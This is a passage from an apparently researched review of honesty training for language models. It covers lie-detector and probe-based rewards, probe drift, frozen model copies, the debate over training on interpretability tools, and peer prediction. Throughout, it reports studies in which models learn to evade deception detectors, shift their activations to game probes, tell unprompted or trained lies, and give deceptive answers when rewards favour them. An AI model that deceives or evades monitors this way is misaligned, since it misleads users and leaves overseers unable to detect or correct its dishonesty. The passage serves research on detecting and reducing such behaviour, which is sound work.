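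### Evasion through wording

The detector read the original model's activations, so the policy could lower its score only by changing its wording. This was enough to evade the detector, even though it was not just reacting to particular phrases. On one question that Cundy and Gleave studied closely, the detector scored a lie above 0.999 when they translated the lie into Russian or put it into verse. But the detector also relied somewhat on phrases common in truthful responses, a weakness that a policy can find by trial and error. Some of the responses that passed were evasive or partly true, so the training may have made the lies milder as well as harder to detect.

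The evasion was also incomplete. Many lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold but well above typical truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion. Other researchers have trained models specifically to evade monitors, with some success, so the risk extends beyond this experiment.

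### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about 0.15 nats from its reference model. Their main measure was undetected deception, the share of responses that are deceptive and that the detector doesn't flag at a fixed threshold.

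With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest (405B). Undetected deception declined reliably with model size when the detector caught at least 80% of lies for Llama, and at least 90% for Qwen. In the larger models, training with a detector this good left less undetected deception than before reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence so far that the method can make a model more honest, although some undetected lies remained and the 405B result comes from a single run.

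Much of the improvement with size came from larger models being less deceptive to begin with. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's deceptiveness predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preference for lies the detector missed. That preference grew with size when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, so larger models were not harder to corrupt in every respect. Some of the small models' "deception" was probably error, since they tended to invent details that weren't in the background facts. A test like MASK would better separate deception from error.

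The larger model still deceived often when the detector was weak. In runs that used the models' own responses and detectors that caught 60–64% of lies, the 8B model deceived on 84% of the test questions and the 70B model on 78%.

The new study also suggests that the 2025 figures were too low for models trained with weak detectors. Its instructions told the GPT-4o judge to count misleading omissions as deceptive, which the judge often missed under the older instructions. For an 8B model trained with a 70% detector, the judge found deception in 57.5% of responses under the older instructions and 74% under the newer ones. Where the two results differed, a human judge agreed with the newer one in 28 of 33 cases. A model can mislead by omission without writing anything that looks like a lie, so an evaluation that checks only for contradictions could overstate how honest the model has become.

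### False alarms

A detector that flags every response catches every lie, so a true positive rate has to be read alongside the false positive rate. The detectors in these experiments had low false positive rates when their training data matched the task. According to FAR.AI's post on the 2026 study, a detector trained on DolusChat and set to catch 90% of lies flagged only 0.3% of truthful responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen.

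Detectors raised more false alarms on data unlike the data they were fitted on. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted other detectors on MASK, or on simple true and false statements, and applied them to DolusChat. At the threshold needed to catch 90% of lies, these detectors flagged 3.7% to 14% of truthful responses for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A change in which model wrote the text was enough to increase false alarms. A detector fitted on text by leading models flagged more than half of the 8B model's own truthful responses at high true positive rates.

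Undetected deception stayed close to its earlier level in these tests. In the standard scheme, a false alarm only sends a truthful response to an expert, who then judges it correctly. But if experts have to check half of all truthful responses, the scheme no longer saves the developer much money.

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, needs no expert labels once the detector is trained. It gives every flagged response a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. With 60,000 lies and a detector that catches 80% of them, this saves about 48,600 expert labels. In a preliminary trial, Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, perhaps because the reward model learned from the false alarms what the detector responds to. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, their models had about 10–20% undetected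 deception, much the same as with expert labels. The variant still performed about as well as expert labelling when the detector flagged half of the truthful responses. They suggest that plainly honest responses may still get higher rewards on average than doubtful ones, but they did not test this.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Researchers need known lies to fit or test a detector, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, uses false answers that models gave when told to lie about statements they otherwise answered correctly. Most of the lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected from their own models came from prompts that asked for deception, but some came without such a request.

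Their detector flagged only 9% of the 8B model's unprompted lies and 2% of the 70B model's. When they compared each lie with a truthful response to the same question, unprompted lies scored higher 53% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and the detector, while prompted lies scored higher at least 90% of the time.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Many of the unprompted lies were subtle, and a few were hardly lies at all. In one, the model disclosed a serious security failure in almost the same words as the truthful version. But subtle, unrequested deception is also the kind ordinary training is most likely to produce, and there is other evidence that detectors handle it badly. The labelled probe described at the start did no better than chance on misleading answers from ordinary RLHF. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that detectors improved with model size on prompted lies, but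 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every detector in that work based on activations or token probabilities performed much worse on models trained to lie.

If a detector catches 9% of lies, the average reward for a lie is 1.73, and if it catches 2%, the average is 1.94. The reward for telling the truth is only 1, so a model would get more reward by lying even if it learned nothing about the detector. A high overall true positive rate can hide a detection rate this low for one type of lie. About 4% of the 70B model's lies in the test data were unprompted. A detector that caught 95% of the prompted lies and 2% of the unprompted ones would catch 91% overall, which meets Cundy and Gleave's recommendation of more than 90%.

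### When the true positive rate is unknown

Neither study tried a label-free detector, so applying their results to one is an inference. The most obvious difficulty is that the developer would not know which side of the turning point the detector was on. Cundy and Gleave set their thresholds using 325 labelled examples. Without labels, a developer can flag the most suspicious tenth of responses but can't tell from that what share of the lies it contains.

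The accuracy of existing methods suggests that many label-free detectors would be too weak. CCS averaged 71% in its original tests. If it were equally accurate on lies and truthful responses, it would catch 71% of lies and flag 29% of truthful responses. A 71% detection rate is in the range where GRPO produced mostly deceptive models. The developer could lower the threshold to catch 90% of lies, but if the scores of lies and truthful responses followed normal curves with the same spread, the detector would then flag about 57% of truthful responses.

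In the standard scheme, experts would sort out those false alarms, but people want label-free signals mainly for questions on which there are no reliable experts. Without experts, the remaining option is the variant that rejects every response the detector flags. A truthful response then gets an average reward of 1 − 2 × the false positive rate. With the lowered threshold, a truthful response would average −0.14 and a lie −0.70, so honesty would still get more reward on average. But a missed lie would still get 2 and an unflagged truthful response only 1, so a policy that learned to avoid the detector would get the most reward by lying.

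Even a known true positive rate would not be enough to predict whether training produces honesty or evasion, because predictable errors are easier to exploit, as in the drug dose example. If a label-free probe caught 95% of lies but tracked what most people believe instead of what is true, the lies it missed would mostly be popular misconceptions, and a reward model might learn this pattern from few examples.

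A small labelled test set would help with the first difficulty. With 100 known lies, the standard error of the true positive rate is at most 5 percentage points, which is enough to tell a detector that catches 60% of lies from one that catches 90%. But the lies have to be of the right kind, because a hundred prompted lies would have made the 70B detector look excellent even though it missed nearly all the unprompted ones.

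A developer who doesn't know the detector's accuracy can still take the precaution of training with DPO or a strong KL penalty. DPO kept deception lower than GRPO did, though it was still not low when the detector was very weak. The KL penalty is less useful if the reference model already misleads people in ways the detector misses, because the penalty will help preserve that behaviour.

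## Can an internal signal stay informative through training?

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read the original model's activations throughout training, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't affect it. Someone monitoring a finished model would usually prefer to read that model's own activations, because keeping the original as well doubles the parameters to store. But training changes those activations even when no reward depends on the detector.

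### How a probe goes out of date

Suppose a linear probe gives truthful answers an average score of −2 and lies an average of +2, and the detector flags anything above 0. If training shifts the activations so that every score drops by 3, the averages become −5 and −1. The detector now misses most lies, but the scores keep the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged and lowering the cutoff to −3 would restore the detector's original performance.

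Training can also rotate the direction that separates lies from truthful answers. A rotation of 60° halves the gap that the old probe measures, and a rotation of 90° removes it. Changing the probe's cutoff can't restore the gap, but refitting the probe can, as long as the activations for lies and truthful answers still differ along some direction.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted probes as reinforcement learning on code changed a 7-billion-parameter model. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. The probes needed labels, and they predicted the correct task from the model's activations rather than measuring honesty. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage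 fell to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

The reason the refitted probe also got worse is less clear. The model's answers became less accurate (from 59% to 51% with ten names to track), so its activations may have held less information about the pairs. However, another measurement in the same study showed no clear trend for refitted probes. Training can also make a property easier to read. In a different model, probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers.

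### When the answers change

*Honesty Is a Race* is more directly about honesty, because its models learned to give false answers that their activations still distinguished from true ones. Most of the experiments used logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof received a reward of b, even when the answer was false. Answering "underivable" received r if the model also listed everything that could be derived and a program accepted the list. If the model gets the list right with probability p, an honest answer to an underivable puzzle receives pr on average, while falsely answering "derivable" always receives b. With a p of 0.77, r must be at least 1.3 times b for the honest answer to receive the higher average reward.

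This comparison predicted the outcomes well. In tests on puzzles, code and school maths, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. Just below 1, a model could still recover if practice raised p quickly enough. At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers fell to 6–48% in four runs, then rose to 68–85%. When the reward for honest answers was a lottery with the same average reward at the start, so that improving the lists brought no extra reward, honesty collapsed in every run at that ratio.

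Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe on labeled puzzles to tell derivable ones from underivable ones. They applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original cutoff it classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, the same false answer the models gave. The scores had shifted much as in the first example above. Someone who checked only the AUROC would not have noticed that the detector now missed most of the bluffs. In the models that ended up honest, the old cutoff still gave 91–99.6% accuracy.

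The researchers conclude that the collapsed models still represented the truth. But the models may instead have remained slightly more inclined to answer "derivable" when it was true, and the probe may have tracked this inclination. The probe results come from one 3-billion-parameter model on one kind of puzzle, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

The AI Security Institute's evaluation of lie detectors is less encouraging. Its researchers trained 13 models to hide something, for example by using a user's gender while denying that they knew it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on truthful answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models told because of a prompt. On the models trained to lie, two activation probes scored 0.52 and 0.65, and a detector based on token probabilities scored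 0.50.

Only some of this fall is clearly due to training. One probe, which uses a follow-up question about whether the model has lied, worked well when a prompt produced the gender behaviour and failed when training produced it. The other probe failed in both cases, so it had never learned to recognise that kind of lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

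Balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff, so part of the fall could be a shift in scores that a new cutoff would correct. The training didn't reward the models for fooling any of these detectors, so a monitor can fail through drift alone. A developer who trains on a probe has to deal with drift as well as gaming.

### Scoring with a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues score the policy's text with a frozen copy of the original model, which prevents drift during training and blocks one route to gaming. Without the frozen copy, a policy could learn to write the same false claim with different activations and get a better score. The policy can still learn to write false claims that the copy's probes misjudge, as Cundy and Gleave's models did.

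When a probe flags a claim as doubtful, the policy decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is this score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance. The probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Scoring with the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

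Only 10 points of the 58% reduction in false claims came from the policy making fewer errors unprompted, which best measures what training did to the model itself. Its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce errors by saying less. But Gemini also judged the final results, so the evaluation would miss any mistakes the probes had learned from it, except where the researchers' manual checks caught them.

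Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts to fix each flagged claim, reading activations once from the frozen copy and once from the trained policy. The share of successful fixes was essentially the same, although they tested only one training run. Choosing the best attempt depends only on ranking the attempts correctly, so this test would miss a shift like the one in *Honesty Is a Race*. The test also measures drift, not gaming, because the reward never depended on the trained policy's activations. Prasad and colleagues think that the intended behaviour was easier for their model to learn than evading the probes, but say that further optimisation could change this.

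In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used the same safeguard against what they call reasoning theater, the steps a model writes after it could already give the right answer. To find where theater begins, they stopped the model's reasoning after each step and asked for an immediate answer. They labeled every step after the first correct answer as theater, which requires an answer key, and fitted a probe on these labels. During GRPO training, they gave no reward to any response with a high average probe score and left it out of the update.

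On 131 programming problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of responses with ordinary training and 7.6% with the filter. The policy could have achieved this drop by evading the probe, so Parekh and Goyal looked for other evidence. GPT-4.1 judged 100 responses from each model without seeing the probe's scores, and rated 73% as faithful with the filter and 49% without it. The difference was smaller when a judge compared responses in pairs and found the ordinary model's response more padded in 57% of them.

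They also checked the frozen probe against new labels made in the same way, and its AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training. The probe had scored only 0.928 on held-out examples when they first fitted it, so the new examples may have been easier. The check also used the frozen copy's activations, so it could not show whether the trained policy's activations had changed. A new probe fitted on the trained policy is more informative about that, and it gave similar figures to the frozen one (29.0% without the filter and 6.9% with it).

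Padding is a milder problem than lying, and a model has less to gain by hiding it. Removing the padding may also have reduced accuracy. The final model solved 18.3% of the problems, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training, but the difference is only four problems and each figure comes from one run.

### Updating the probe as the model changes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments without a frozen copy. The probe reads the activations of the model under training and gives each token a score z, where a positive score indicates the unwanted property. With a single probe, the cost of each token is

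cost = max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3, one with a score of −0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and one with a score of −1 or less has a loss of 0. A reward measures only how well each response did, whereas this method calculates how every parameter of the model affects the loss. Training can therefore move the activations directly towards a lower score, while a KL penalty limits changes on ordinary requests. The danger remains without this direct route, since *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that an ordinary reward penalty based on a probe also led a model to shift its activations.

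The comparison between frozen and updated probes comes from experiments on harmful requests, not honesty. In one model, a version of Mistral 7B with no built-in moderation, answers to direct harmful requests scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is the most harmful. Training with a frozen linear probe lowered this only to 0.61, although the loss measured by the probe fell to zero. Training had moved the activations for both harmful and harmless answers to the harmless side of the cutoff while leaving them separate from each other, which gamed the probe but kept the AUROC intact. A newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.88, the same as before training.

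In the other version, the probe trained for another 2,000 steps after each model update, using the same labelled texts but the model's new activations. If all the activations shift together, an updated probe moves its cutoff with them, so the model gains little from the shift. Harmfulness fell to 0.06. The probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training, so by the end the original probe would no longer have measured the right direction.

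The less harmful answers weren't always sensible. The models refused explicitly in at most 1% of cases. Another model, a version of Llama with its refusals removed, answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other responses were broken text. Fine-tuning the Llama models on harmless conversations alone made them highly harmful again, while the standard Llama model stayed safe.

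The results on honesty were better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B for 30 updates, using labelled examples in which a model had followed or ignored an instruction to deceive. They then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which compares answers under pressure with neutral ones. They continuously updated all the probes in this experiment.

| Training | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| One linear probe | 63% |
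| A set of non-linear probes | 70% |
| A set of linear probes | 75% |

The trained model's answers stayed coherent and relevant, and it kept at least 95% of its performance on general tests. When asked to write a post proving that the Earth is flat, it listed the usual claims and rebutted them. In the role of a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology, the original model denied that members had targeted critics, but the trained model admitted that they had. The trained model's neutral answer was correct in both cases, so it had not become "honest" by changing that answer to match the lie.

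The gains are probably somewhat smaller than those in the table. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The researchers also used these same prompts to choose the stage of training with the highest honesty, out of up to 30, which favours lucky results. Using a separate set of prompts for the final measurement would remove this bias.

New linear probes, fitted on the trained models to test whether dishonesty was still detectable, had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples from the dataset used for training, compared with 0.99 for the original model. They also scored at least 0.99 on a different deception task. On MASK, the AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.72 or 0.69 afterwards, depending on which probe was used in training. With 100 examples of each kind, a fall of 0.04 could easily be chance. The low score before training is the bigger problem, because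 MASK is closer to a chatbot's work than tasks that instruct the model to deceive.

A high AUROC on labelled texts shows that the model's activations still distinguish those texts, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe would catch new lies the model learned to tell during training. An example from harmfulness probes hints at this difference. One model trained against such probes answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe. A new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in the recipe, so the probe was partly detecting the topic.

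### Which remedies need labels

All the probes in the table below learned from labels, but the remedies depend on them to different degrees.

| Study | Activations used in training | Probe during training | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | Frozen | Gemini with web search |
| Parekh and Goyal | Frozen copy | Frozen | Forced answers and an answer key |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Model under training | Frozen or updated | Labelled honest and dishonest, or harmful and harmless, texts |

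The frozen copy doesn't need labels. A developer could fit a CCS probe on the original model, freeze both, and use them to score the policy's text. The policy then couldn't game the probe by changing its own activations. But if the probe tracked what most people believe, training would still reward popular misconceptions, and freezing the probe would preserve that error.

A developer could perhaps do without Parekh and Goyal's labels by looking for the first point at which the forced answer matches the model's final answer, rather than the first point at which it is correct. This would measure when the model settles on an answer, right or wrong, which is arguably what "theater" refers to.

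Some shifts can also be corrected without labels. Repeating CCS's normalisation on the trained model would remove any shift that affects all the "yes" texts, or all the "no" texts, equally. With an ordinary probe, a developer who knows that half the statements are true could put the cutoff at the median score. This might have worked for the logic puzzles, where the researchers controlled the mix, but developers rarely know what share of a chatbot's answers are lies.

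Rotation is harder to correct because it requires a new probe. The updated probes in the fine-tuning study used the same labelled texts each time, so they needed the original labels but no new ones. CCS could be refitted on its contrast pairs without any labels. None of the studies in this section tested this, so we can only infer how well it would work.

One difficulty would be keeping track of which of CCS's two groups of answers means "true". If each update changes the model only slightly, the developer could choose the assignment that agrees with the previous probe on most questions. A more serious difficulty is that CCS has no labels to tie a refitted probe to truth, and it tends to find whatever feature is prominent. If training made the model represent a reviewer's likely beliefs more strongly than the truth, a refitted CCS probe might switch to tracking those beliefs, and the next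 round of training would then reward the model for matching them.

The developer could compare the old and new probes' answers on a fixed set of questions. A sudden fall in agreement would be a good reason to stop and investigate, but it would not show which probe was right. If the switch happened gradually, each probe might agree closely with the one before it while the last agreed little with the first. Comparing every new probe with the original as well would help catch this, although ordinary drift in the original probe would also lower their agreement.

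### Should internal signals be kept for monitoring?

In a 2025 post, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Interpretability tools, such as probes, are used to examine what happens inside a model. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the objection is that a model may learn to evade the tools people use to audit it without behaving any better.

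The argument for keeping these tools out of training is that developers need them to check the model. If training rewards only good outputs, a developer can still look for signs of trouble in the model's written reasoning. If training also targets the reasoning, the developer can look at the activations. Once training targets those too, there may be nothing left to check that the model has not been under pressure to disguise. On this view, a modest improvement in honesty might not be worthwhile if it makes the remaining lies undetectable.

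Defenders of research on such training reply that all training uses imperfect measures, and that only experiments can show whether activations are more fragile than outputs. They also argue that interpretability includes many tools, so a model that evades a linear probe for lying might still be readable with a non-linear probe or a tool that describes activations in words. They add that training tends to find the easiest way to lower its loss, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the intended behaviour is to learn. Prasad and colleagues' result fits this argument, though their frozen copy had also removed one of the easier ways to fool the probe.

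Critics worry that a company may adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it damages monitoring. They think the company should first have to show that it doesn't. This is a strong objection to using the technique in products on current evidence, but a weaker one to small experiments, which are the only way to get the missing evidence.

Even people who support the research disagree about whether to update probes during training. A model that has evaded a frozen probe may still be readable with a new one. But if the probe is repeatedly updated, the model can keep evading it only by making the property unreadable to every probe of that type. Updating might therefore damage monitoring more than freezing the probe would, even if it works better in the short term.

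The fine-tuning experiments are weak evidence against this worry. After training with updated probes, new linear probes worked nearly as well as before, although some later layers became harder to read in a variant that fitted a completely new probe after every update. The runs lasted only 30 to 50 updates, whereas Prasad and colleagues' training took 360 steps and the coding run that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied took 2,400. An effect that builds up slowly could easily have gone unnoticed.

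Companies are working on both uses. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, wants to use these tools to control what a model learns from each training example, an approach it calls intentional design. It says it plans to develop this approach responsibly.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes monitoring as an increasingly urgent use of interpretability at Anthropic. The company runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Monitoring is becoming more urgent partly because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful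 for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

If written reasoning reveals less, developers have more reason to train on activations, but they also lose more if that training makes activations unreadable. One compromise, which Cundy and Gleave recommend, is to train on one signal and keep another for checks. The two signals should differ as much as possible, because probes fitted on similar data may rely on the same direction and fail together. A developer with only a few hundred labels might do better to use them for the check rather than the training signal, since two label-free signals could both track the same popular misconception.

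## Can comparing models make honesty pay without labels?

Peer prediction asks several people about the same thing and pays each by how well their report helps predict someone else's. The payment doesn't depend on a right answer, so the method needs no labels. Economists designed it for people who know they are paid for their reports and will lie if lying pays more, which makes it a natural candidate for training.

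### Paying for useful reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) set out the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with online product reviews as the main application. Simply paying reviewers for agreeing with each other would encourage them to hide unusual experiences. In one of the paper's examples, 65% of buyers have a good experience with a product. A buyer who has a bad one lowers her estimate of the chance that the next buyer will have a good one, but only to 54%. If she were paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she would therefore report a good experience.

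Peer prediction uses a buyer's report to calculate probabilities for the next buyer's report, then pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the next buyer actually reports. If she honestly reports "bad", the system gives the next buyer a 54% chance of reporting "good", which matches her own belief, and her expected payment is −0.69. If she reports "good" instead, the system puts that chance at 71%, which she knows is too high, and her expected payment is only −0.75. Adding the same constant to every score would make the payments positive without changing which report earns more.

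The same calculation works for two models answering yes/no questions. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that the models' honest answers match 70% of the time. A truthful model then earns

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61

on average. If it reverses its answers while the other stays honest, they match only 30% of the time, and it earns 0.3 × ln 0.7 + 0.7 × ln 0.3 = −0.95.

Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither model can gain by changing its strategy alone. But if both models ignore the question and always say "yes", they always match, and each scores ln 0.7 = −0.36. This is also an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honesty does.

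### Comparing answers across questions

One remedy is to use several questions and subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. When each question has two possible answers, a model's reward is the rate at which it agrees with the other model on the same question, minus the rate at which its answer to one question matches the other model's answer to a different question. Two models that always say "yes" agree equally often in both cases, so their reward is zero.

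| Strategy | Average log score | Average payment with two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −0.61 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| One reverses its answers (its own payment) | −0.95 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Both always say "yes" | −0.36 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both reverse their answers | −0.61 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) extended this approach to more than two answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. In their correlated agreement mechanism, no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty, and honesty gives a strictly higher reward than reporting without looking at the question. The designer must know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, but not how often (*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, 2021). Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that learns these pairs from reports on many questions, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

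The last row of the table remains a problem in principle, because two models that both swap "yes" and "no" get exactly the same reward as two honest ones. As with CCS's mirror-image probes, a few questions with known answers would reveal the swap.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, also from 2004, needs only one question. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes it as the first peer prediction mechanism that does not require the designer to know how people's information is related. Each answer earns

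information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which applies peer prediction to language models, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a question from a 1982 college entrance test. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, but the obvious answer is 3, which even the test's writers gave. People who work this out can usually see why others would say 3, but people who say 3 rarely expect anyone to say 4.

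Suppose 30% of people say 4 and predict that 20% will say 4, while the other 70% say 3 and predict that only 5% will say 4. The geometric mean of the predictions for 4 is about 7.6%, well below the actual 30%, so 4 scores about 1.4. The answer 3, which a majority vote would pick, is less common than people predicted and scores about −0.25.

The Bayesian Truth Serum score measures whether an answer is more common than people expect, so it can't help if nobody gets the question right. A false rumour that had spread further than people realised would also score well. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the method to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

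### From reviewers to language models

Qiu and colleagues replace the reviewers with language models and use another model, the expert, to calculate the probabilities. The score for one model's answer, the source, depends on how much it helps the expert predict another model's answer, the target:

score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The researchers give the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. They record the probability the expert assigns to the target's actual text, including the reasoning. They then repeat this without any of the source's answers and subtract the second probability from the first.

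Their first theorem assumes that all the models and experts share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about how the models' answers are related. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score. This is because, when the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. A model can't increase mutual information by replacing its honest answer with something computed from that answer.

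In the yes/no example, honest answers score −0.61 − ln 0.5, or about 0.08. Two models that always say "yes" score 0 if the expert has learned this habit, because it already predicts "yes" before seeing the source's answer. But if the expert still assigned "yes" and "no" equal probability, and estimated that the models' answers matched 70% of the time, each model would score ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. Honest answers are therefore sure to score highest only if the expert keeps up with changes in the models' behaviour. Three earlier answers may be enough to reveal that a model always says "yes", but probably not to reveal a subtler habit.

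The second theorem allows the models and experts to have different priors, provided that these are drawn independently from one population and the differences between them are bounded. With enough models and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, though the theorem doesn't show that it is the one with the highest reward. For four-option questions where everyone gives each option at least a 1% chance, the formula requires about 7,500 models and as many experts to ensure, with 95% probability, that nobody gains more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem does little to explain experiments with four models and one expert.

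### Can a weak expert recognise deception?

To test the scores, Qiu and colleagues prompted copies of the same model either to answer honestly or to give false but extremely convincing answers. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 135 million to 7 billion. For comparison, they asked each expert to judge the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert.

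It also tended to work better as the difference in size grew. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who has to predict what a defendant will say. A capable juror can work out much of the answer alone, so an informant's testimony has little effect. A weaker juror depends on the testimony, so honest testimony helps more and misleading testimony does more harm.

The pattern was less regular in other experiments. The table shows how often the honest copy of a model scored higher than the deceptive copy. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

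| Expert | Scoring Qwen2.5-7B | Scoring Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 67.1% |

The three smallest experts did best for the larger Qwen model, but the best expert for the smaller one was almost five times its size. Using the 3B expert on the 7B model would have favoured deception more often than not.

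The choice of expert mattered just as much for predicting whether answers were correct. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert, while a 7B judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when one of the measures can only be right or wrong. The correlation between average score and average accuracy by subject was 0.50. It was about 0.8 for mathematics, close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

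They recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers. This is sensible, but the method then needs some labels in practice, and an expert that works on mathematics may not work on other subjects.

Prompted lies may be easier to recognise than learned ones, so Qiu and colleagues also tested the RLHF-trained model from Wen, Zhong and colleagues. Small experts were again effective at distinguishing its answers from honest ones.

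### Training on the score

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1-8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They also generated answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored these answers with SmolLM-135M. They then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. They drew the questions from a set of about 37,000 covering 85 subjects and used the answer key only to measure the results.

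The training recovered most of the accuracy that the deceptive fine-tuning had removed. It worked better than training on the ratings of a 7B judge, although the peer prediction expert was about 50 times smaller than the judge. The training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment doesn't show that the score can make a model more honest if it wasn't trained to deceive.

The experiment applied little of the optimisation pressure that matters most, though Qiu and colleagues take its result as a sign that peer prediction withstands optimisation. DPO trained the model on answers written in advance, three-quarters of them by models that were trying to be honest. Under GRPO, a policy generates its own answers during training, so it might discover false ones that score well, as happened with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector.

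### Models are not independent witnesses

The theory is about honesty, so models that sincerely share a mistake don't contradict it. But shared mistakes make the score a worse guide to accuracy, and shared training data makes them likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or basic design. More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that one model rarely repeated another's consistent errors, but their questions were open-ended. With four answer options, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance.

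A more serious problem is that a model may know both what is true and what most people believe, and earn a higher reward for reporting the popular belief. Suppose two models' honest answers match 70% of the time, but their estimates of popular opinion match 90% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the two-question reward is 0.2 for honesty and 0.4 for reporting popular opinion. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each model has only one private answer to report or distort.

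Miller and colleagues recognised the same difficulty in people. An employee may have one impression of a plan and another of what the boss will think of it. They note that no scoring rule can extract only the first impression, so the employee becomes at least partly a yes-man. They suggest asking about each relevant matter separately, but a model could still give the popular answer when asked for the true one.

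### Will training settle on honesty?

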